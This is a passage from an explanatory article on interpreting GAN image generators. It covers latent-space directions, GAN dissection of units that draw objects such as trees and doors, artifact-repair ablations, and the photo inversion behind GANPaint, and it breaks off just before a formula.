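# Finding meaningful units and directions in GANs: GAN dissection and unsupervised direction discovery

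## How a GAN makes an image and where it can be edited

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of pictures to make new ones of the same kind, such as faces, bedrooms or cars. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. The generator, the half of the system that makes the pictures, turns a list of random numbers into a grid of coloured pixels. It is never given a definition of a window or a smile, but its pictures contain windows and smiles, so something inside it must control them.

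Since 2015, researchers have searched trained generators for those controls. One approach, GAN dissection, examines the generator's individual units and checks which objects appear in the picture when a unit is active. Another looks for directions, which are fixed lists of numbers that age a face or turn a car around when added to the generator's input. Much of this work is unsupervised, meaning the search uses no labels, though people may name the results afterwards. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, but GANs are comparatively easy to analyze because they make a picture from a short code in a single pass.

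### Training

A GAN has two networks. The generator G turns a latent vector z, the list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes in an image and returns an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the pair to counterfeiters and police, and wrote their contest as

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E is an average over many samples. Each round of training first adjusts D's weights so that it separates a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones more accurately. It then adjusts G's weights so that D gives the generated images a higher probability of being real. With unlimited capacity, the process would end when generated images followed the same distribution as real ones and D returned ½ for everything. Actual training often goes wrong. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in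 *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, list the usual failures, among them mode collapse, where the generator returns the same output for many different inputs.

The formula places no direct requirement on the inside of G, because the discriminator receives only finished images. If some part of the generator corresponds closely to trees, that is a by-product of training, and we can't assume it in advance.

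Researchers usually judge a generator's output by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate image classifier, Inception, converts every real and generated image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

A lower FID is better. A generator scores badly if its images look wrong, and Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) point out in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that it also scores badly if they lack variety. Because FID describes thousands of images at once, it can show that a kind of edit damages image quality, but not whether the edit changed the intended attribute.

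### From latent vector to pixels

Most of the research uses three designs, of which Progressive GAN is the simplest. Karras, Aila and colleagues trained it on 30,000 face photographs in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), starting with images of 4 × 4 pixels and adding layers until the output reached 1024 × 1024. In the finished network, z has 512 numbers and enters only at the first layer, which turns it into 512 grids of 4 × 4 numbers. Each unit, also called a channel, produces one grid, called its feature map.

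The next layer is a convolution. Each unit computes one position of its grid by taking the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around that position in all 512 grids below, multiplying each of those 4,608 numbers by a learned weight and adding the results. A function then divides negative sums by five. The unit uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. After every second convolution, the network doubles the height and width of the grids. Each layer has 512 units up to a resolution of 32 × 32, and the number then falls as the grids grow, reaching 16 at 1024 × 1024. A final layer combines those 16 grids into red, green and blue channels. The generator has 23.1 million weights.

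Each position in a feature map corresponds to a region of the image. For a 1024 × 1024 image, one cell of an 8 × 8 feature map corresponds to a block of 128 × 128 pixels. The 512 numbers in the latent vector don't correspond to particular regions, and changing any one of them can alter the whole image.

BigGAN, by Brock and colleagues, generates images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the user picks the class. It feeds z into later layers as well as the first. In the 512 × 512 pixel version, z has 160 numbers, split into eight chunks of 20. The first chunk enters the first layer. The network joins each of the other seven to a list of 128 numbers representing the class, and a learned linear layer converts the combination into a gain and an offset for every channel in one block of the network. A variant called BigGAN-deep passes all of z, which has 128 numbers, to every block. Feeding z into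 later layers was meant to let it act directly on features at several resolutions, and it improved performance by about 4%.

StyleGAN keeps z out of the image-making layers altogether. In the design of Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, a separate mapping network of eight layers first turns z into another list of 512 numbers, w. Image-making starts from a learned 4 × 4 grid with 512 channels, the same for every picture. At each layer a learned linear function converts w into two numbers per channel, a scale and an offset. The layer standardises the channel's feature map xᵢ and then applies them:

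new xᵢ = scaleᵢ × (xᵢ − mean(xᵢ)) / sd(xᵢ) + offsetᵢ.

These numbers are the channel's style. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which drops the offset and keeps one scale per channel. It multiplies all the convolution weights that take input from a channel by that channel's scale. A style number acts on a whole feature map, so it turns the channel up or down across the entire image. Fine random detail, such as where single hairs fall, comes from noise that the network adds at each pixel.

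Each layer takes its style separately, so a program can give different layers different w's. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 layers from one face to another, the second face took on the first one's pose, face shape and glasses. Copying the styles of the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Copying those of the remaining layers transferred mainly the colours.

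### Where an edit can go

StyleGAN2 therefore offers four codes to change, and researchers name the space of possible values of each one:

| Space | What one point in it holds | Numbers, for 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input z | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output w, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | one style number per channel | 9,088 |

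In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman report that 6,048 of the numbers in S control feature maps and the other 3,040 control side layers that convert feature maps into colour. Ordinary images occupy only a small part of W+ and S, because a single w of 512 numbers determines each image. Edits in these two spaces can produce combinations of styles that no z would give, which is useful for control but can also produce broken images.

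Editing an image along a direction means adding a multiple of a fixed vector n to its code and running the generator again. In Z, the edited image is G(z + αn), where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the change. The same addition works on w, on the w's of a few chosen layers, or on the style numbers.

To edit an image through units in the network, the program runs the first layers, overwrites the feature maps of the chosen units, and then runs the remaining layers to produce the image. Setting the units to zero is called ablation, and setting them to a fixed high value is called insertion. The program can overwrite just a few cells of the grid, so a unit edit can target one place in the image.

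### Entanglement

A direction or unit is entangled if it changes several attributes at once, and disentangled if it changes only one. Karras and colleagues explain how entanglement could arise by imagining a training set of faces with no long-haired men. Training draws z from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and every region of Z has to produce an acceptable face, so the mapping from Z to faces has to bend to leave out the missing combination. A straight step in Z towards "more masculine" may then also shorten the hair. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

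They tested this with a separability score. For each of 40 facial attributes, they fitted a flat boundary between the codes of faces with and without the attribute, then measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side a code was on. A lower score means the attributes are easier to separate. An improved Progressive GAN scored 10.78 in Z and the full StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W, but the two models differ in most of their architecture. The researchers also added the eight-layer mapping network to the older generator, which lowered its score to 6.52 when measured in W but raised it to 170.29 in Z. Wu and colleagues later found that S is even less entangled than W.

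### Arithmetic on faces

Editing along a direction goes back to Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their generator, DCGAN, turned 100 random numbers into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. Language researchers had already found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on the latent vectors of faces. A later tutorial, *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), describes the glasses example, in which man with glasses minus man without glasses plus woman without glasses gives woman with glasses.

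Arithmetic on the vectors of single faces gave unstable results, so Radford and colleagues averaged the vectors of three faces for each concept. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces, which suggests that the structure is in Z and does not come from adding similar pictures. They also took the difference between the average vectors of faces looking left and faces looking right to get a "turn" vector, and adding it to the vectors of random faces changed their pose. These results come from a small number of pictures judged by eye.

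The same paper describes an early attempt to edit images through units. It used a sample of 150 generated bedrooms, with hand-drawn boxes around 52 windows, to fit a simple classifier that distinguished activations inside the boxes from those elsewhere. It then removed all 200 feature maps to which the classifier gave a positive weight. The generator mostly left windows out of new bedrooms, sometimes putting doors or mirrors in their place, and image quality fell. Because all 200 maps were removed at once, the experiment could not show which of them mattered.

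### InterFaceGAN: directions from labels

An average of three faces makes a rough direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used far more faces, and their method, InterFaceGAN, became a standard point of comparison for work without labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs, to score pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.
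2. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors and score each one.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. Use 70% of them to fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors.
4. Take the unit vector n at right angles to the boundary, known as its normal, and edit with z + αn.

On Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the 6,000 held-out extreme faces. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy fell to between 75.3% for age and 90.3% for pose. Some of that drop may come from classifier errors, since the classifier is least reliable on intermediate cases. The 80.1% for glasses is hard to interpret because Progressive GAN seldom generates them, so always answering "no glasses" might be just as accurate.

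Moving z along n changed the intended attribute smoothly at first, but Shen and colleagues found that faces pushed more than about 5 units from the boundary no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random draws of z lie more than 5 units from a given boundary.

Some of the directions were entangled. The cosine between two normals is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Pose and smile were close to 0 with everything else, but age and gender came out at 0.49, and gender and glasses at 0.52. In the training photographs, older men wear glasses more often than other people do, and the generator had picked this up. Shen and colleagues corrected for it by subtracting from one direction the part that lies along another:

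n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

Subtracting the overlap between the age and glasses directions worked in Z, where it made it possible to add glasses without ageing the face. It did not work in StyleGAN's W, because two directions can be perpendicular and still change the same thing in the picture. The age direction in W was already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along it still added glasses.

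The labels can be unreliable. Wu and colleagues report that a lipstick classifier can miss lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier can miss grey hair on a woman, because such classifiers absorb the correlations in their training photographs. Labels also cost money, and Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) object in *GANSpace* that each new control needs its own supervision. The more basic problem is that even with free and accurate labels, a labelled search finds only what somebody thought to look for. It can establish that a generator has a direction for smiling, but to learn what else the generator varies, in faces or in churches and cats, researchers needed methods that propose candidates without starting from a list of attributes.

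## GAN dissection: units that draw objects

In Progressive GAN, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it, so if the finished picture contains a tree, the output of the fourth layer must already hold everything the generator needs to draw that tree. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked in *GAN Dissection* how the layer encodes the tree. The information could be spread across all 512 units, with no small group more involved in trees than in anything else, or a few units could be responsible for trees, while the others could change without affecting them.

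GAN dissection splits the generator in two at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn the latent vector z into a stack of feature maps, r = h(z), and the remaining layers turn r into the picture, f(r). The goal is to find a set of units U such that an object in one part of the picture depends mainly on the values of U in the same part of the feature maps, and hardly at all on the other units.

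The search has two phases. Dissection compares each unit's feature map with the outlines of objects in the picture. Intervention forces units off to test whether the objects disappear, and on to test whether they appear. Dissection alone is not enough, because a unit could be active wherever there are trees but contribute only the shade underneath them.

### Matching units to objects

Dissection needs object outlines for thousands of generated pictures. These come from a segmentation network, a separate network trained on labelled photographs, which assigns an object class to every pixel. For one unit and one class, such as "tree", the procedure is:

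1. Generate a picture and keep the unit's feature map.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture, interpolating between the grid points.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold t. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Run the segmentation network on the picture and mark every pixel that it labels as tree.
5. Repeat for a sample of pictures and calculate how far the two masks overlap.

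The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask),

where both counts run over the whole sample. An IoU of 1 means that the masks coincide, and 0 means that they never meet.

As an example, take a picture of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, of which 10,000 show trees. An invented unit might give these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Pixels in the unit's mask | Tree pixels among them | IoU | I/H |
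|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Low | 20,000 | 8,500 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| So low that every pixel passes | 65,536 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0 |

At the high threshold, the masks share 6,000 pixels and together cover 8,000 + 10,000 − 6,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.50. Lowering the threshold includes more tree pixels but also many more non-tree pixels, so the IoU falls.

For each unit and class, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold t with the highest ratio of mutual information I to joint entropy H, shown in the last column. Each pixel has two yes-or-no properties: whether the unit exceeds t there, and whether the pixel shows a tree. I measures how much knowing one property reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the total uncertainty in the pair. The ratio is 1 if each property determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, the high threshold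 has the highest ratio of the three. Bau and colleagues chose t on a different set of pictures from the one they used to compute the IoU.

IoU performs well as a score for a unit's label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a label. One test removes half of the correct labels at random and the other adds extra ones, and a sound score should drop in both cases. Only five scores passed, including IoU. A common shortcut, which uses only the inputs that activate a unit most, failed. For a unit that responds only to pets, it would rate the label "animal" as highly as "pet". The tests covered vision and language models but not GAN generators.

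The segmentation network in *GAN Dissection* recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object's bounding box as four more parts. They labelled each unit with the class it matched best. They counted the match if the IoU was above 0.05 and the masks for the unit and the class agreed on more than 75% of pixels.

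An IoU of 0.05 is a low threshold for large objects. Suppose a class covers 10% of all pixels, and a mask covers another 10% scattered at random. The two overlap on 1% of pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053, so a mask with no relation to the object would pass. If the class and the mask each cover 1% of pixels, the IoU expected by chance is only 0.005, a tenth of the threshold. A score just above 0.05 is therefore better evidence that a unit matches a small object, such as a lamp, than a large one, such as a wall.

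### The objects that units match

The best units far exceed the threshold. In a generator trained on dining rooms, unit 65 of the third layer matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the unit's mask and the tables cover equal areas, this means about half of the mask lies on a table. The unit matches tables that differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so it is not tied to one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of the fourth layer matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

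Other units match the same objects. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units in the same dining-room layer match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the living-room layer match sofas. Some of the 65 may be weak matches, because sofas fill a large part of many living rooms.

The classes that units match depend on the training pictures. Without being given a list of objects or parts, a generator trained on kitchens learned units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and one trained on conference rooms learned separate units for people's heads and bodies.

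What a unit matches also depends on its layer. Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal convolutional layers of a living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units matched anything, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, the matches were mostly materials, edges and colours. Object units are most common in the middle of the generator, after it has turned z into a rough layout and before it works on surfaces, whereas in an image classifier, which runs from pixels to a label, they are most common near the end.

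Middle layers, however, have coarse grids. In the generators that make 256 × 256 pictures, layer 4 has an 8 × 8 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Even a unit that activated only for door handles could not produce a mask with a door handle's outline, which limits the IoU that small objects can reach.

Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of Progressive GAN by counting matches. The baseline had the fewest. The next version gave the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures at once, and had matching units for over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials. A further version rescaled the unit values at each grid position, and the number of matching units rose by 19%. Image quality improved along with these counts. The number of matching units also grew as a bedroom generator trained. These results fit the idea that better generators have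 more recognisable units, but three versions of one design are too few to establish that this is always true.

### A different threshold in the 2020 paper

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the work and simplified the threshold, so that each unit's mask covers the 1% of positions where that unit is most active, whatever the class. In a kitchen generator with 15 convolutional layers, layer 5 matched the widest range of objects and parts. With an IoU above 0.04, 19 of its units matched objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material.

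We can't compare these counts with the earlier ones. A mask that covers 1% of all pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a class that covers 10%, because the overlap is at most 1% and the union at least 10%. If the class covers more than a quarter of all pixels, its IoU with the mask can't reach 0.04. Fixing the threshold at 1% therefore removes many doubtful matches with large objects, but also some good ones.

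The threshold can affect the kind of label as well as the number. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a test on 100 units in which lower thresholds produced more colour labels and higher thresholds produced more object labels. The paper attributes this to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation. If that also holds in generators, the label "table unit" describes only what a unit does when it is strongly active.

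### Checking the labels against people

In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with people's descriptions. For each of 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, five to nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at the pictures in which the unit was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

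Dissection gave 154 of those 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. The label matched the word people had chosen for 104 of them, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "curtain" where people had written "window". In a second round, most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. This agreement is good, but it covers only units that people can describe, and they did not settle on a word for the other 311 units, about 60% of the layer.

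The five errors arose because people saw only the 20 strongest pictures for each unit, while the program used 1,000. One unit marked mostly sofas in its top 20 but mostly ceilings in the larger sample, so a label based on the top 20 would be wrong most of the time.

Dissection gave no confident label to the remaining 47 of the 201 units. It can only match units to the segmentation network's classes, and some of these units had no suitable class. For example, one unit responded to the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some training pictures, which the network had no class for.

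*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a method that writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a fixed list. People described the active regions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, including 8,736 units in two BigGAN generators, and a captioning model learned from their descriptions. For a new unit, MILAN looks for a phrase that fits the unit's 15 most activating pictures but would be unlikely for units in general, which discourages vague phrases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human descriptions, it scored 0.49 and 0.52 on new units from the two BigGAN generators when its training included other units from the same generator, and 0.34 when it had trained only on classifiers. The phrases still describe where a unit is active, not what it causes.

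The segmentation network also makes errors. Bau and colleagues give its average IoU on objects as 23.4%, so the outlines that dissection treats as correct are often rough. The network makes more errors on distorted pictures. In bedrooms from an older, weaker GAN, it labelled some regions as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating FID on the pictures that activated each unit most and ignoring units that scored 55 or higher.

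### Forcing units off and on

Even an accurate label only records a correlation. To test causes, Bau and colleagues used ablation and insertion on a set of units U at chosen grid positions P:

- Ablation: x_a = f(r, with U set to 0 at P)
- Insertion: x_i = f(r, with U set to k at P)

Here k is a list of fixed values, one per unit. Each is the unit's average activation at places where the object is present. If U controls trees, there should be more trees in x_i than in x_a. The average causal effect of U on class c is the difference:

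δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where s_c is the amount of class c that the segmentation network finds at P, and E is an average over pictures and positions. They divided s_c by its usual average so that rare and common classes are comparable. For example, if trees normally cover 10% of pixels, 14% after insertion and 4% after ablation, then δ = (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.10 = 1.

Objects usually depend on more than one unit, so the next step is to find the best set. Trying them all is impossible, since there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number α between 0 and 1 for each unit, which works like a dial. At the chosen positions, partial ablation changes r to (1 − α)r, and partial insertion changes it to αk + (1 − α)r. A unit with α = 0 keeps its own value, and a unit with α = 1 takes the forced value completely. The program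 then looks for the dial settings that minimise

−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises high settings, so a unit's dial goes up only if the unit contributes enough, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search runs as follows:

1. Start each unit's α in proportion to its IoU with the class, with the best-matching unit at 1.
2. Sample grid positions. Half of them contain the object. The other half do not, but would contain it if every unit took its value from k.
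3. Adjust α by small steps that reduce the total, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
4. At the end, keep the 20 units with the highest α and set the rest to zero.

The sampling rule is used because most positions provide no useful information about rare objects. For example, positions in the sky would help little in identifying door units, because no setting of the units produces a door there.

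For the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and took the 20 units with the highest IoU. In a church generator, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. How well a unit matches an object is therefore a fair guide to whether it helps draw that object, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

### Removing objects

How much an ablation removes depends on the object. In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues searched for 20 units for each of five object classes, ablated them, and measured the share of each class's pixels that disappeared across 1,000 pictures. Ablation erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

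How easily an object can be removed also depends on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but they were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the generator drew smaller or fewer windows, or replaced them with similar objects such as paintings.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional the object is in the training pictures. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the generator may never have learned to draw these rooms without them. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. The limit of 20 units could also explain part of the result. If more units contribute to chairs than to curtains, removing 20 will affect the chairs less. Ablating progressively larger sets of units for each class would help separate the two explanations.

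Removing the trees from the church pictures left the rest of the scene much the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator computes parts of the building that the trees hide in the final picture. But the later layers might instead use the visible building to fill the gap with a plausible wall once the tree signal is gone. We can't tell which is happening from the edited pictures, because a generated church has no real wall to compare with. In either case, the network represents the tree and the building separately enough that removing the tree leaves a coherent building.

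### Adding doors

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator to their fixed values at a single grid position. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, angle, material and style suited the building. Since the forced values were identical every time, the differences between doors must have come from the rest of the feature maps. The 20 units appear to make the generator draw a door, while the activations around them determine what it looks like. Where there was already a door, the same change made it bigger.

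Doors appeared in walls, most readily where there was already a window. In most other places, including trees and sky, nothing happened. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every grid position in 10,000 pictures, forcing each unit to its top-1% level, and found the same pattern. They also built a painting tool in which brush strokes switch such sets of 20 units on or off.

Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers to see where the door was lost. They divided the change in each unit by that unit's usual size and averaged the results for each layer. The effect grew after layer 4 and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings and smaller near trees and sky. They write that the later layers can suppress the door, but that their method can't explain how.

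Later layers may actively suppress doors in the sky, as the word "veto" suggests, but the measurements would look much the same if a door needed two signals, one from the door units and one from units for the surrounding wall. The second signal would be missing in the sky. One could test which explanation is right by forcing door and wall units on together in a patch of sky.

### Units that produce faults

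Generators also produce pictures with faults, called artifacts, such as smears, stray patterns or melted objects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of 512 units in layer 4 and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious artifacts. Setting those 20 units to zero removed many of the artifacts without changing the parts of the pictures that looked right.

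The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random ablation, which is about what guessing would give.

The FID figures come from 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the 20 units. They show that ablation repairs bad pictures, but they don't measure how much it improves the generator's ordinary output, which has less to repair and includes good pictures that ablation could damage. The reported size of the effect also varies between write-ups. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives an FID of 52.87 before ablation and 32.11 after it, with a preference of 79.0%.

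A person still has to look at pictures to choose which units to ablate, so Bau and colleagues tried to automate the choice. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, calculated FID on the 10,000 that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also on the hand-picked list. Ablating the 20 automatically chosen units lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as much as ablating the hand-picked ones.

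Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, ran a harder test. They labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and judged 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms to be faulty. They then collected 1,000 faulty pictures from each generator and compared several repairs. The table gives the FID after each one:

| Units changed | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
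|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units matched to faulty regions | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| The same, reduced gradually over several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |

The automatic method from *GAN Dissection* helped with churches and bedrooms but made faces worse than random ablation did. One reason is that a unit can have a poor FID because the images that activate it most are unusual rather than faulty. In the church generator, for example, the unit with the fifth-worst FID of 512 was most active on images that looked natural.

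Tousi and colleagues got better results by treating a fault as another kind of object. They trained a classifier to tell faulty pictures from normal ones, used it to mark the regions that made a picture look faulty, and scored each unit by its IoU with those regions. Their best version reduces the chosen units in successive layers, but not fully to zero. Human raters judged about half of the repaired pictures to be normal.

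These repairs have side effects. Several units can contribute to the same fault, so turning off only a few may miss some of them, but turning off more also damages trees and buildings. In some face images, a repair that should have changed only the background also removed the person's glasses.

A later method needs neither labels nor a second network. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, found that activations behind faulty regions tend to be high only in a small part of latent space and to drop quickly when z changes. They scored units by how sharply this happens and ablated 100 of them. Their measure of realism rose for StyleGAN2 pictures of cars, cats and people, and barely changed for horses. For Progressive GAN, it rose slightly for faces but fell for bedrooms and churches. Across all these studies, the evidence that particular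 units contribute to faults is stronger than the evidence that ablating them reliably fixes those faults.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Most of these ablations set units to zero, but nothing in training makes zero mean "absent". Progressive GAN shrinks negative values but does not remove them, so units can also take values below zero. If later layers have rarely received zeros from a whole set of units at once, a change in the picture could be partly a reaction to the unusual input, and not only an effect of losing what those units normally contribute.

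Researchers who study language models have the same worry. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are usually outside the range of states that occur in training, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in small image classifiers.

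The evidence for generators is mixed. Bau and colleagues found no loss of realism after zeroing 20 random units, which suggests that zeros alone do little harm. But when Tousi and colleagues ablated random units, the FID rose by about six points in all three generators. Removing trees or people is still convincing, because we wouldn't expect strange inputs to remove one class neatly and leave the rest of the scene intact. Smaller changes, such as tables that shrink, are harder to interpret.

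Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, generate two pictures and combine the chosen units' feature maps from one with all the other maps in that layer from the other. The remaining layers then produce a hybrid picture. This avoids invented values because the generator produced each unit's values itself, although the combination may be new. Averaging the pixel changes over many such pairs maps the region that the units influence. The method needs no segmentation network, so it can detect effects that aren't in a list of named objects, but someone still has to work out what each effect is.

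### Single units and groups of units

Besserve and colleagues also argue that single units may be too small to study individually, because the values of many units rise and fall together. They group units that influence similar regions and swap each group as a whole.

The kitchen generator has a unit for parts of windows, number 314. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to predict whether a picture contained a large window. On 800 pictures with one and 800 without, they were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them too, and calling 314 "the window unit" is just a convenient way to say that it often takes part in drawing windows.

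In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) studied how classes are encoded by using the units in every layer together. They enlarged all the feature maps to the size of the picture, so that each pixel had an activation from every unit. For each class they learned one weight per unit, summed the weighted activations, and assigned each pixel to the class with the highest total. On Progressive GAN churches, this method reached an average IoU of 51.3% with the segmentation network's labels, compared with 53.0% for the better of two more complex, nonlinear methods. Across nine generators, the weighted sum was at most 8% behind in relative terms, and in seven it was within 3.5%.

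So a weighted sum of the generator's activations can recover the layout of objects almost as well as a more complex method can. This encoding is simple, but it may be spread over many units, since the weighted sum can use all of them. A unit's weight also doesn't show whether the unit helps to draw the object, which only an intervention can test. The ablations and insertions test this for sets of about 20 units, but they don't settle whether single units are better building blocks than other combinations of the same activations.

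## Editing photographs, finding missing objects and rewriting weights

A program can remove a tree from a generated image of a church by changing the feature maps from which the generator made the image. A photograph has no such feature maps, so to edit it in the same way, a program must first find internal values from which the generator would produce that photograph. This search is called inversion. The group that developed GAN dissection needed inversion to build a photo editor, and they discovered objects that generators leave out by looking at photographs that inversion failed to reproduce. They later moved from editing images to editing the generator's weights.

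### Painting on a photograph

*Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes the method behind GANPaint, which extends the painting tool from GAN dissection to real photographs. The fourth layer of a Progressive GAN outputs feature maps r, which hold 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers, and the later layers f turn r into a picture. To edit a photograph x, the program finds an r for which f(r) resembles x, changes r where the user has painted, and runs f again.

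The inversion starts with an encoder, a network that takes in a picture and estimates its r. The program then adjusts r in small steps to reduce

‖x − f(r)‖₁ + 10 Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(f(r))‖₁.

The first term adds up the colour differences pixel by pixel. The second compares the features that VGG, an image classifier, computes from the two pictures, where Fᵢ stands for the Mᵢ features of layer i. It penalises differences in shape and texture that a pixel comparison can miss.

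When Bau and colleagues tested this on pictures made by the generator, the recovered values had a correlation of about 99.9% with the true ones. On real photographs, the reconstruction had roughly the right shapes and colours but the wrong details.

For many photographs, no value of r gives a close match, so a better search would not find one. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and the 32,768 numbers in r can't produce every combination of them. The generator was also trained only to make convincing churches, not to reproduce any particular one.

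Bau and colleagues therefore adapt the generator to the photograph. They leave the early layers unchanged, because those determine which objects appear and where, and adjust only the last five. A small extra network produces corrections δᵢ, with one number for every position in every feature map, and the program multiplies the output of layer i by 1 + δᵢ. With f′ as the corrected layers, it trains the extra network to minimise

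‖(f′(r_edited) − x) ⊙ (1 − mask)‖₁ + 0.1 Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖².

The mask is 1 where the user has painted and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The first term therefore includes only the unpainted part of the photograph. The second term keeps the corrections small. Bau and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the late layers directly, but the generator then became too sensitive to small changes in r, and edits produced artifacts.

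The adaptation takes 1,000 steps and just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor. On unedited photographs, it reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels, or a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range. Stopping after 100 steps gave 24.6 decibels, or about 6%. GANPaint has to repeat the adaptation after every edit, so it shows a rougher preview while the user paints.

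A brush stroke picks an object class c and some cells of the 8 × 8 grid. The program then applies the insertion formula from dissection, with an added strength s:

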